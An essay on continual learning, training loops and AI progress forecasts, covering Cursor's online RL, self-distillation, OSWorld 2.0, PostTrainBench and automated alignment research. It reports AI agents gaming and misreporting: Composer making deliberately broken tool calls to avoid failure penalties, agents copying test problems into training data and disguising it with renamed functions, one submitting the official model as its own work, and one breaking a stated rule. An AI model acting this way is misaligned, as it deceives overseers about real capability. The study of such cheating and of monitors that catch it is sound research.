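Astra might have practised on games of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and gives the example of an agent trained on many artificial games that resemble the test games. The foundation wants to exclude such gains from its official ranking because it defines general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system wasn't designed or trained for.

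Its main defence is a set of private games, which use a wider range of rules than the 25 public ones and overlap with them only a little. ARC Prize says that keeping these games hidden stops anyone from memorising them, but a developer can still write thousands of similar grid games to train on. ARC Prize believes that training on generated puzzles, whether deliberate or not, has already weakened its two earlier tests. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzle, although the instructions hadn't mentioned colours.

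ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't establish whether OpenAI had trained it on similar games. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Practice could plausibly explain much of the rise. Zeng and colleagues found that training in more small puzzle environments made models better in ones they hadn't seen, and the same might happen with grid games. Astra still had to discover the rules of the hidden games, but practice could have taught it to try each key once, watch what moves and test a theory before relying on it. In Chollet's terms, this would be system-centric generalisation, because the developer had prepared for games like these. Supporters of broad training could still welcome the result, because varied practice would have produced a fast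 learner, if only within one kind of game. Results on grid games don't show whether the same habits would help a model find its way around an unfamiliar company.

### Why one user is not enough

Updating the weights avoids the need for a growing cache, because the weights stay the same size however much a model learns. But training changes them slowly. Patel argues that a session with one person may contain more than enough for a human to learn from, but too little to train a better model. He says the products that do learn from use have all learned the same thing from a huge number of people.

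His example is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so every suggestion gets feedback. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

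0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor sends out a new version, collects users' reactions and is ready to train again within 1.5 to 2 hours. Two hours of use produces about 33 million requests. A programmer who made 2,000 a day would need 45 years to supply as many.

The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but far from learning how a particular company's software works.

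Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. In a comparison between versions, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

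The model also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers had to notice both behaviors and change the rewards.

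This is continual learning in the sense that the weights keep improving after release. It also closely resembles a dedicated training loop, with customers supplying the tasks and engineers maintaining the grader. Cursor's team is exploring versions tailored to individual organisations, but an organisation with 50 programmers will produce far less data than all of Cursor's users.

### Moving one session into the weights

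On-policy self-distillation is a way of getting more from a small amount of experience. It relies on the fact that a model with useful material in its input performs better than the same model without it. The better-informed copy can then act as a teacher. For the biologist's slides, the process might look like this:

1. The biologist corrects the model on a few slides, and the developer saves the session.
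2. The model looks at another slide without the saved session and writes an answer. This copy is the student.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the session in its input, reads the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training changes the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After enough repetitions, the model should answer like the teacher without needing the session.

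Suppose the student gives the word "macrophage" a probability of 80% and "debris" 20%, while the teacher, having seen the corrections, gives them 20% and 80%. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Here it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Training reduces the divergence by making the student less sure of "macrophage" on slides like this one.

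This method doesn't require anyone to build a grader, and the teacher gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. It also differs from training the model to predict the session's transcript. As Patel says, people don't get better at their jobs by memorising everything that happened each day.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On tasks that required choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with an expert's answer to the same question in its input. It could have copied that answer, but the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which suggests that it was doing more than copying.

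They also measured how far each approach moved the model from the original, because larger changes tend to damage old skills. A copy trained directly on the experts' answers had moved 1.26 nats, which means it gave its own outputs about 3.5 times the probability that the original would have given them, on a geometric average. The teacher was 0.68 nats away, which corresponds to about twice the probability.

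When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation let it learn each new skill without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary training on the experts' answers, performance on each skill dropped once the model started learning the next. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is a serious obstacle to updating a model every time someone corrects it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage on programming problems, where self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than the standard RL algorithm GRPO. Training on the teacher's answers did worse on both learning and forgetting.

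*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that ordinary training makes the student imitate the teacher and overwrites whatever conflicts, whereas self-distillation makes smaller changes to answers the student already gives. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that self-distillation still treats the teacher as the complete solution, so nothing in the method limits how far it pushes the student towards the teacher. That could be a problem if the biologist made a mistake.

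These experiments don't yet show a model learning from a week of one person's work. Shenfeld and colleagues used prepared collections of expert answers. To teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, they took about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and generated roughly five times as much text, in the form of questions and answers, for ordinary training. The original articles would have filled a fifth of a million-token context window.

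Cursor has used self-distillation in a commercial model, though not to learn from individual customers. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the developers correct the model when it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. They insert a reminder listing the available tools at that point in the attempt, use the model with the reminder as the teacher, and update the weights for that step only. Ordinary RL would hardly correct this mistake, because one bad step among hundreds barely affects the final score. The developers still chose the mistakes and arranged the hints, so the method improves the training loop but doesn't replace it.

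### Practising at night

Patel describes a more speculative method he calls dreaming. After a day's work, a model would build a simulation of what it had seen, practise in it and update its weights. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, is a small precedent. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step.

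In effect, the model would build its own training loop for one user's job. Drexler and others expect this kind of engineering to be automated, and this would extend the automation to a single laboratory, where no company would pay people to do the work. It would also have the same problem as the simulated restaurant, because a model can't practise dealing with customers it doesn't know how to simulate.

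### Whether longer inputs are enough

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the course AI is on. He thinks somebody will solve it eventually, but that the result will be a new type of AI rather than an improvement to today's systems. He also isn't sure people should want it. Feeds such as TikTok's already learn continually from their users, and he would rather not give a company's far more capable model the same hold on people through private conversations.

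Amodei's position is similar in practice, since he thinks long inputs and broad training together may be enough for most of what he expects from AI. Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and in February 2026 he thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Patel thinks models must eventually store what they learn in their weights, partly because compression helps people generalise. He says that people who can recall random tables of numbers years later often struggle with abstractions. This analogy is loose because a model can keep a transcript in its cache and a general lesson in its notes at the same time. His stronger argument is about waste. Serving users takes 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power, but almost none of the information models gather during that work improves them.

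*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with amnesia who can't form new long-term memories, and suggests that research on updating a model's weights may be closer to success than most people assume. Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, is one of the companies forming around this idea. It aims to train a team's knowledge into the weights, so that a model has as much knowledge of the company as an employee who has worked there for several years. This is still a goal, with no measured result so far.

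The answer probably depends on the job. A few dozen labelled slides and the biologist's comments would fit easily into a current context window, so memory wouldn't limit a model learning to recognise her macrophages. If it can't learn the difference with those examples in context, self-distillation won't help, because the teacher would be no better at the task than the student. Patel's video editor is a better case for updating the weights. Her judgement, which she would struggle to write down, comes from hundreds of hours of footage and months of reactions to her cuts, too much to fit in any current cache.

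## Which training loops can be built, and how far AI systems build them

When a model can't learn a skill on the job, someone has to build a dedicated training loop for it. Nobody knows how to build one for some of the most valuable skills, but AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building them for others.

### Why a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that for models to improve quickly at a task, it must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A task is grindable if thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Patel uses this to explain why models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at programming and mathematics, even though a program can check whether an order went through as easily as it can check whether code passes its tests.

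A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository with a feature missing, then throw the copies away. The same agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Even if the bots weren't blocked, each purchase would change the shop for the next agent. If two agents took the same steps and only one found the item in stock, training would reward one and penalise the other for an accident.

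Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in November 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that a model can practise only in an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Each attempt must start afresh, the developer must be able to run many attempts, and something must score them.

Patel mentions other reasons for the slow progress at computer use, including the shortage of good visual material in pre-training. So the slow progress fits his argument but doesn't prove it.

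### Businesses, court cases and elections

Patel's harder examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. Anyone can check the results, but most take months or years to arrive. A developer also can't change one speech and rerun the election to see whether the speech mattered.

A model trained with GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. An election happens once, so the model would learn nothing from it, whoever won. Other algorithms compare the result with a prediction, but accurate predictions require many earlier results, and voters and opponents change in the meantime. RL researchers have long regarded environments that change and can't be reset as an open problem.

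A model could practise parts of some of these tasks. A developer can replay last year's market prices, for example, but the replay would not show how other traders would have reacted to the model's orders. A model could draft the same legal brief a thousand times, but the judge would see only one version.

One reply is to copy the environment. Barber and Denain describe a clone of Airbnb in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a clone of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, in which it looks up companies' growth rates. Patel expects AI systems to get much better at using computers once they can program well enough to write faithful clones themselves. He adds that writing the clones is good programming practice.

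Cloning works well for software, because a copy of a checkout page only has to respond to clicks the way the original does. A copy of an election would need voters, and although a developer could have other models play them, the developer would have to know how real people react, as with the simulated restaurant.

The other reply is transfer, meaning that a model trained on enough tasks it can replay will also manage those it can't. AI companies are betting on this. Patel suggests that a successful model could have advised Lyndon Johnson on his 1948 Senate race and improved on his own judgement, and could have built SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. He says nobody knows whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce such a model. In the experiments on smaller models, skills transferred best between tasks that needed similar reasoning, which is a reason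 to doubt that they would transfer from office software to Texas politics.

### Computer use by late 2026

Patel's argument implies that computer use should improve quickly once developers have good copies of the software, and it has improved quickly on short tasks. The tasks in OSWorld, the standard test, take a person about two minutes. By August 2026, the best system completed 90.2% of them, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Models score a little lower when graders check intermediate steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on *OSWorld-Pro*, which checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld (Dong, 2026).

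The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, match it with bank and email records, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. An email that arrives midway changes the task, and the agent must ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

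The researchers faced the same obstacle as the developers in Patel's example. Live websites change their layouts, block bots and can't be reset, so the team built and hosted its own versions of 31 services, including email, a bank and a team chat. The results therefore show how well models work in the kind of copy that a developer could also use for training, and are weaker evidence of how well they work on the live web.

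Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which graders combine in two ways. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two results as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that scored 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks would get 80% on the partial measure and 33% on the binary one. An expense claim with one wrong account code might earn 0.9 even though the finance department would reject it.

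| Model | Source of the score | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – |

The Snorkel figures come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, as of November 2026, run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the scores in the last two rows themselves, and Steel.dev, a site that collects such scores, warns against ranking them with the rest. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, while OpenAI used a subset that, according to *RSIAgent*, leaves out 26 of the 108 tasks. Snorkel's two runs of Opus 5, both at maximum effort, differ by 13 points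 on the binary measure, with no explanation given, so smaller gaps between models mean little.

Even the lower Opus 5 result is well above the best score from June, but models still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model shown completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble clicking or typing. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

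These results support Patel's expectation that computer use would improve with more training, but they don't show what caused the improvement. The companies don't say how much their models practised on cloned software, and a generally better model would also lose track of fewer instructions.

Spreadsheets show that models can do poorly even on tasks that are easy to replay in training. A developer can copy a workbook as easily as a code repository, and companies have trained models on Excel for at least a year. Yet on MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks, OpenAI's Astra had the highest pass rate, at 15.8%. The tasks may be very hard. Graders used in training may also reward the parts of a workbook that are easy to check, while the experts who wrote this test require more.

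Developers still work on such skills directly. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Models that write tasks for other models

XLANG Lab tried using a language model to propose tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*. The model produced ideas quickly, but it invented unrealistic files, and its workflows often combined unrelated operations. It also failed to anticipate other valid ways to solve a task, which made reward hacking possible. The researchers still used the model for ideas, but a small team of trained annotators created about 90% of the final tasks.

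AI agents were more useful for checking. For each task, a coding agent wrote a first set of tests for the grader. Two people then did the task, and several agents attempted it to expose loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. People still decided what counted as a correct solution.

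Other researchers are trying to automate more of this. An AI-generated podcast, *How a Two-Agent Trick Unlocked Large-Scale Training for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), describes CUA-Gym, a May 2026 paper on producing computer-use environments and checkable tasks in large numbers. According to the podcast, CUA-Gym argues that computer use lagged because nobody had built the machinery for producing training data, and that screens are not fundamentally harder than code. This view agrees with Patel's about the cause but is more hopeful about the remedy. The podcast is a second-hand summary, though, and XLANG Lab's experience suggests that producing many tasks is easier than producing good ones.

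### Agents that train small models

Writing tasks is only part of a training loop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could handle the training. Each agent had ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to improve a small model's score on a test. The model had been through pre-training only, and the agent had internet access but was given no training data or starter code. The agents worked with 28 combinations of four models, of up to about 4 billion parameters, and seven tests.

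In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model, Gemma 3 4B, at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and did a final training run on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Running Claude cost $4.62.

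The table compares the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the untrained models and with the official versions that their developers trained for general use. The scores are averages over the four models.

| | Overall | Calling software functions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Untrained, with examples in the input | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
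| Trained by Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Official version | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 | 70.2 |

The agent, Opus 4.6, tripled the untrained models' score, but a few examples in the input can produce much of that gain without any training. Models fresh from pre-training often give the right answer in the wrong format, which such examples can correct. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored only 5.1 points higher overall than untrained models given examples. Function calling alone contributed about 5.5 points under the benchmark's weighting, so on the other six tests combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the models given examples.

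Agents sometimes outperform professional teams at training models for function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's official version scores 67%. However, Google was building a general assistant, while the agent's model only had to do well on this one test. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can do focused training but can't yet match the broad training that expert teams provide.

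All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Only the Claude agents used RL, always after fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. Most of the agents therefore did not run the kind of RL loop that AI companies use to train new skills.

Later agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.52 untrained and 44.81 in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.48, closing about 79% of the gap, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.77. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% of the gap, but that was an average over four models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's version again beat the official one at function calling, 93.5 to 84, but scored far lower at creative writing, 13.57 to 49.20. Several groups have also raised scores by giving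 agents more structure, such as a shared memory of earlier attempts.

### Cheating by the builders

An agent can raise a test score without teaching the model anything. Rank and colleagues had another AI model judge each run's code for signs of this, and gave any run the judge flagged the untrained model's score. In one round of evaluations, the judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent, received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which hid the copying. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

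GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used them to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in its context by then. The same agent often trained on the function-calling test itself, whose questions are in a public file labelled "train". The judge evidently cleared the run that scored 89%, but it can miss violations, so that result deserves some caution.

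When an agent running a training loop trains on the test, it produces a high score but no new skill. A company that relied on the score would move on to the next skill too early, so someone also has to build a separate test that the agent can't see.

### Training the trainers

Researchers are also building a training loop that teaches models to run training loops. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks like those in PostTrainBench. The researchers can train a model on agents' attempts at these tasks to build the skill into its weights.

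Training a small model is grindable in Patel's sense, because every agent can start with the same model and a program can score the result. But repeated attempts are expensive. Rank and colleagues put the cost of ten hours on the graphics processor at up to $30, so 64 attempts at one task would cost up to about $1,900, not counting the cost of the agent. The largest training runs are far too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so an agent would have to learn on small models and transfer the skill to large ones.

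### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic has published several studies in which agents train models to behave more safely. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

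The largest of the studies appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request gets past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output
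- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a supplied source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Each behaviour had a dedicated training loop in which five AI agents did the engineer's work for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

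A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, a model that goes from 40% to 70% on a safety test has closed (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 50% of the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each behaviour, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the results, so it is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained baseline on a test the agents never saw. When agents had only one test to work with, the result didn't generalise. That agrees with the evidence that varied practice transfers better than narrow practice, so somebody has to supply several good tests for each behaviour.

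Other abilities may have declined more than the study's summary implies. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents passed the human ideas after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the best agent method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

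Another part of the study gives better evidence about what people contribute. The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Expert direction seems to have added little for problems with good tests and a large published literature. The agents also relied on that literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed the same earlier paper.

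Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what an AI company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on that same audit.

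A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the winning methods involved cheating. All the figures come from Anthropic's own research programme.

Chen and colleagues expect progress to be harder on failures that have no test yet and on failures that appear only after a model has worked for days. An agent can try hundreds of fixes if each takes half an hour, but not if each takes a week to evaluate, so Patel's limit applies to automated trainers too.

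### How much AI research AI systems do

Choosing a skill, writing its tests and recognising a misleading result are also part of AI research. AI companies have tried to measure how much of all this research their models do. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

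OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still direct the work and set priorities. This claim, too, rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

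An outside test was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

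Unlike in PostTrainBench and Anthropic's alignment study, no program could score these attempts. The agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, and experts judged the results. Developers can collect more expert judgements, but each one takes time, and researchers may need years to find out whether a new idea was important. Choosing what to investigate is therefore much harder to train through repeated scored attempts than engineering is.

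## What each answer implies for the speed of AI progress

People who disagree about training loops can still agree on how long automation will take. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when their forecasts would match and when they would differ by years.

### Ten thousand loops

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks to automate, each needs its own four-week training loop, and developers can run 100 loops at a time. Covering the whole list takes

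10,000 / 100 × 4 = 400 weeks

or nearly eight years. If broad training supplies most skills, as Amodei expects, perhaps 90% of the tasks need no loop of their own, and the remaining 1,000 take 40 weeks. If every task does need a loop, but AI systems do the engineering and run 1,000 loops at a time, the full list also takes 40 weeks. A forecaster who only wants to know when AI systems will cover the list can ignore the difference. The companies paying for the training can't. At the earlier price of $2 million per loop, running 1,000 loops instead of 10,000 would save them $18 billion.

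Developers would probably start with the most valuable tasks. If the top 1,000 tasks accounted for half of all wages, running 100 loops at a time would cover them in 40 weeks, even if every task needed a loop. So the answer may have little effect on when AI could do half of paid work but a large effect on when it could do nearly all of it.

The list may also keep growing. Patel points out that the small, local tasks in a job change from day to day, even for the same person. In the example, 100 loops finish 25 tasks a week. If 20 new tasks appear each week, the list shrinks by five a week and takes 2,000 weeks to clear. If 30 new tasks appear each week, developers never catch up.

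| Tasks that need a loop | Loops at a time | No new tasks | 20 new tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 400 weeks | 2,000 weeks |
| One in ten | 100 | 40 weeks | 43 weeks |
| All | 1,000 | 40 weeks | 43 weeks |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

### Feedback that takes years

The list could also include a few tasks like building a business, where the result takes two years to arrive. If a model needs five rounds of practice at such a task, and each round depends on the lessons of the one before, learning it takes ten years, whether developers run 100 loops or a million. More copies can try more approaches in each round but can't make the results arrive sooner. With these tasks added, the last task on the list takes ten years in every row of the table.

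The wait gets shorter only if the model needs fewer rounds. If general training brought a model to the level others reach after four rounds, it would need only one more, which would take two years. A model that could learn the right lesson from one bad month might not have to wait for the final result. People become chief executives without having practised the job, so five rounds can't always be necessary. For tasks like these, the speed of progress depends heavily on whether models generalise broadly, learn as people do, or only have faster engineers building their training loops.

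Slow steps also limit what a very capable system can achieve. Amodei told Patel that even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, people would still have to manufacture the drugs, get them approved and deliver them. COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, and health workers are still trying to eliminate polio decades after the first vaccine.

### Thirty person-years or millions

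Byrnes expects takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, to be very short. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a new, brain-like kind of AI does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario for the coming years, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years, but even one million person-years would take ten thousand people a century, so a fast takeoff in that scenario requires AI systems to do most of the research.

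Byrnes estimates that the calendar time between the two points will be zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both within the same week. He thinks one gaming graphics card could supply about enough computing power to train such a system from scratch, though he expects researchers to use more and finish in a couple of weeks.

He thinks imitating human text makes language models useful early, but that what people already know naturally limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. It would do little that language models can't until it had nearly reached human understanding, and would then keep improving by the same method.

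In the worked example, this AI would need no training loops, so the number of tasks would hardly matter. The main uncertainty is when someone will discover the algorithm. Byrnes said "probably 5 to 25 years" in 2025. He expects a more sudden takeoff than most forecasters do, but not necessarily an earlier one.

A commenter objected that researchers would build weaker and less efficient versions first. The commenter roughly estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best player, and concluded that somebody with a huge data centre would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another reader pointed out that evolution built the brain in small steps, each useful in itself. The design might contain 20 separate discoveries, and a system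 with half of them might be an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker.

Byrnes replied that a half-finished system would do nothing impressive that existing AI couldn't, so the 30 person-years in his estimate wouldn't have started yet. That makes the estimate easier to defend but less informative, because much of the difficult research may come before the starting point. A third reader supported him by comparing the system to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place.

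Byrnes hasn't changed his numbers. After later studying how language-model algorithms had improved, he wrote that he stood by the essay. In July 2026, he added a note arguing that any long series of gradual improvements in language models comes from their dependence on data and computing power, and that the same pattern wouldn't apply to brain-like AI.

### Five to ten years, or one to three

In December 2025, Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, or until roughly 2031 to 2035. He expected AGI within a decade or two. He also expected companies to copy each other's early methods quickly, so no company would get far ahead. He thought AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. In his mid-2026 essays, he still treats learning on the job as a breakthrough to come.

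Amodei's forecast sounds much more optimistic. He told Patel in February 2026 that his "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably one to three years away. He called this a 50/50 hunch, and gave it a 90% chance of happening within ten years. He expected AI to do programming from start to finish within one or two years.

The two forecasts are compatible, because Patel's is for human-level continual learning and Amodei's is for a result that he thinks may not require it. Long inputs and broad training might let models do most office work by 2029, even if human-level continual learning doesn't arrive until 2033. The two disagree about jobs like the video editor's, where Amodei thinks long inputs could replace most on-the-job learning and Patel doubts it.

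Even people who expect fast progress may not spend as if they were certain of it. Amodei said that revenue might lag behind the technology by a year or two, or conceivably five. If Anthropic bought computing power for 2027 at a trillion dollars a year and its growth came a year late, it would go bankrupt. A company's cautious spending is therefore weak evidence that its leaders secretly expect slow progress.

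The commenter who discussed restaurants with Byrnes thought that whether AI systems learn a new skill through dedicated or general training would make little difference to the speed of takeoff. The 40-week results in the table support this view where AI systems can build training loops quickly and cheaply, but the ten-year tasks support Byrnes's doubt that they always can.

### From automated coding to research judgement

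AI research involves far fewer tasks than the whole economy, and those tasks are so valuable that AI companies would pay for a dedicated training project for each one. Some of these projects already exist, such as those in which agents practise training small models. Research judgement, the ability to choose experiments worth running and to interpret the results, is harder to train.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, models these abilities in stages. The first stage ends with Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers could still be useful at that point, since the definition only compares the two losses. The model then covers how AI systems acquire research judgement, and finally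 ability in other kinds of work.

Once coding takes little time, better judgement about which experiments to run speeds up research more than even faster coding does. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. Faster coding would shorten the preparation, but the company would still get about five improvements a month. A system that chose experiments well enough for one in five to succeed would produce about 20 with the same computing power.

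In the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. A later update shortened the group's timelines only slightly, although the forecasters said they had become more confident in the model and its evidence.

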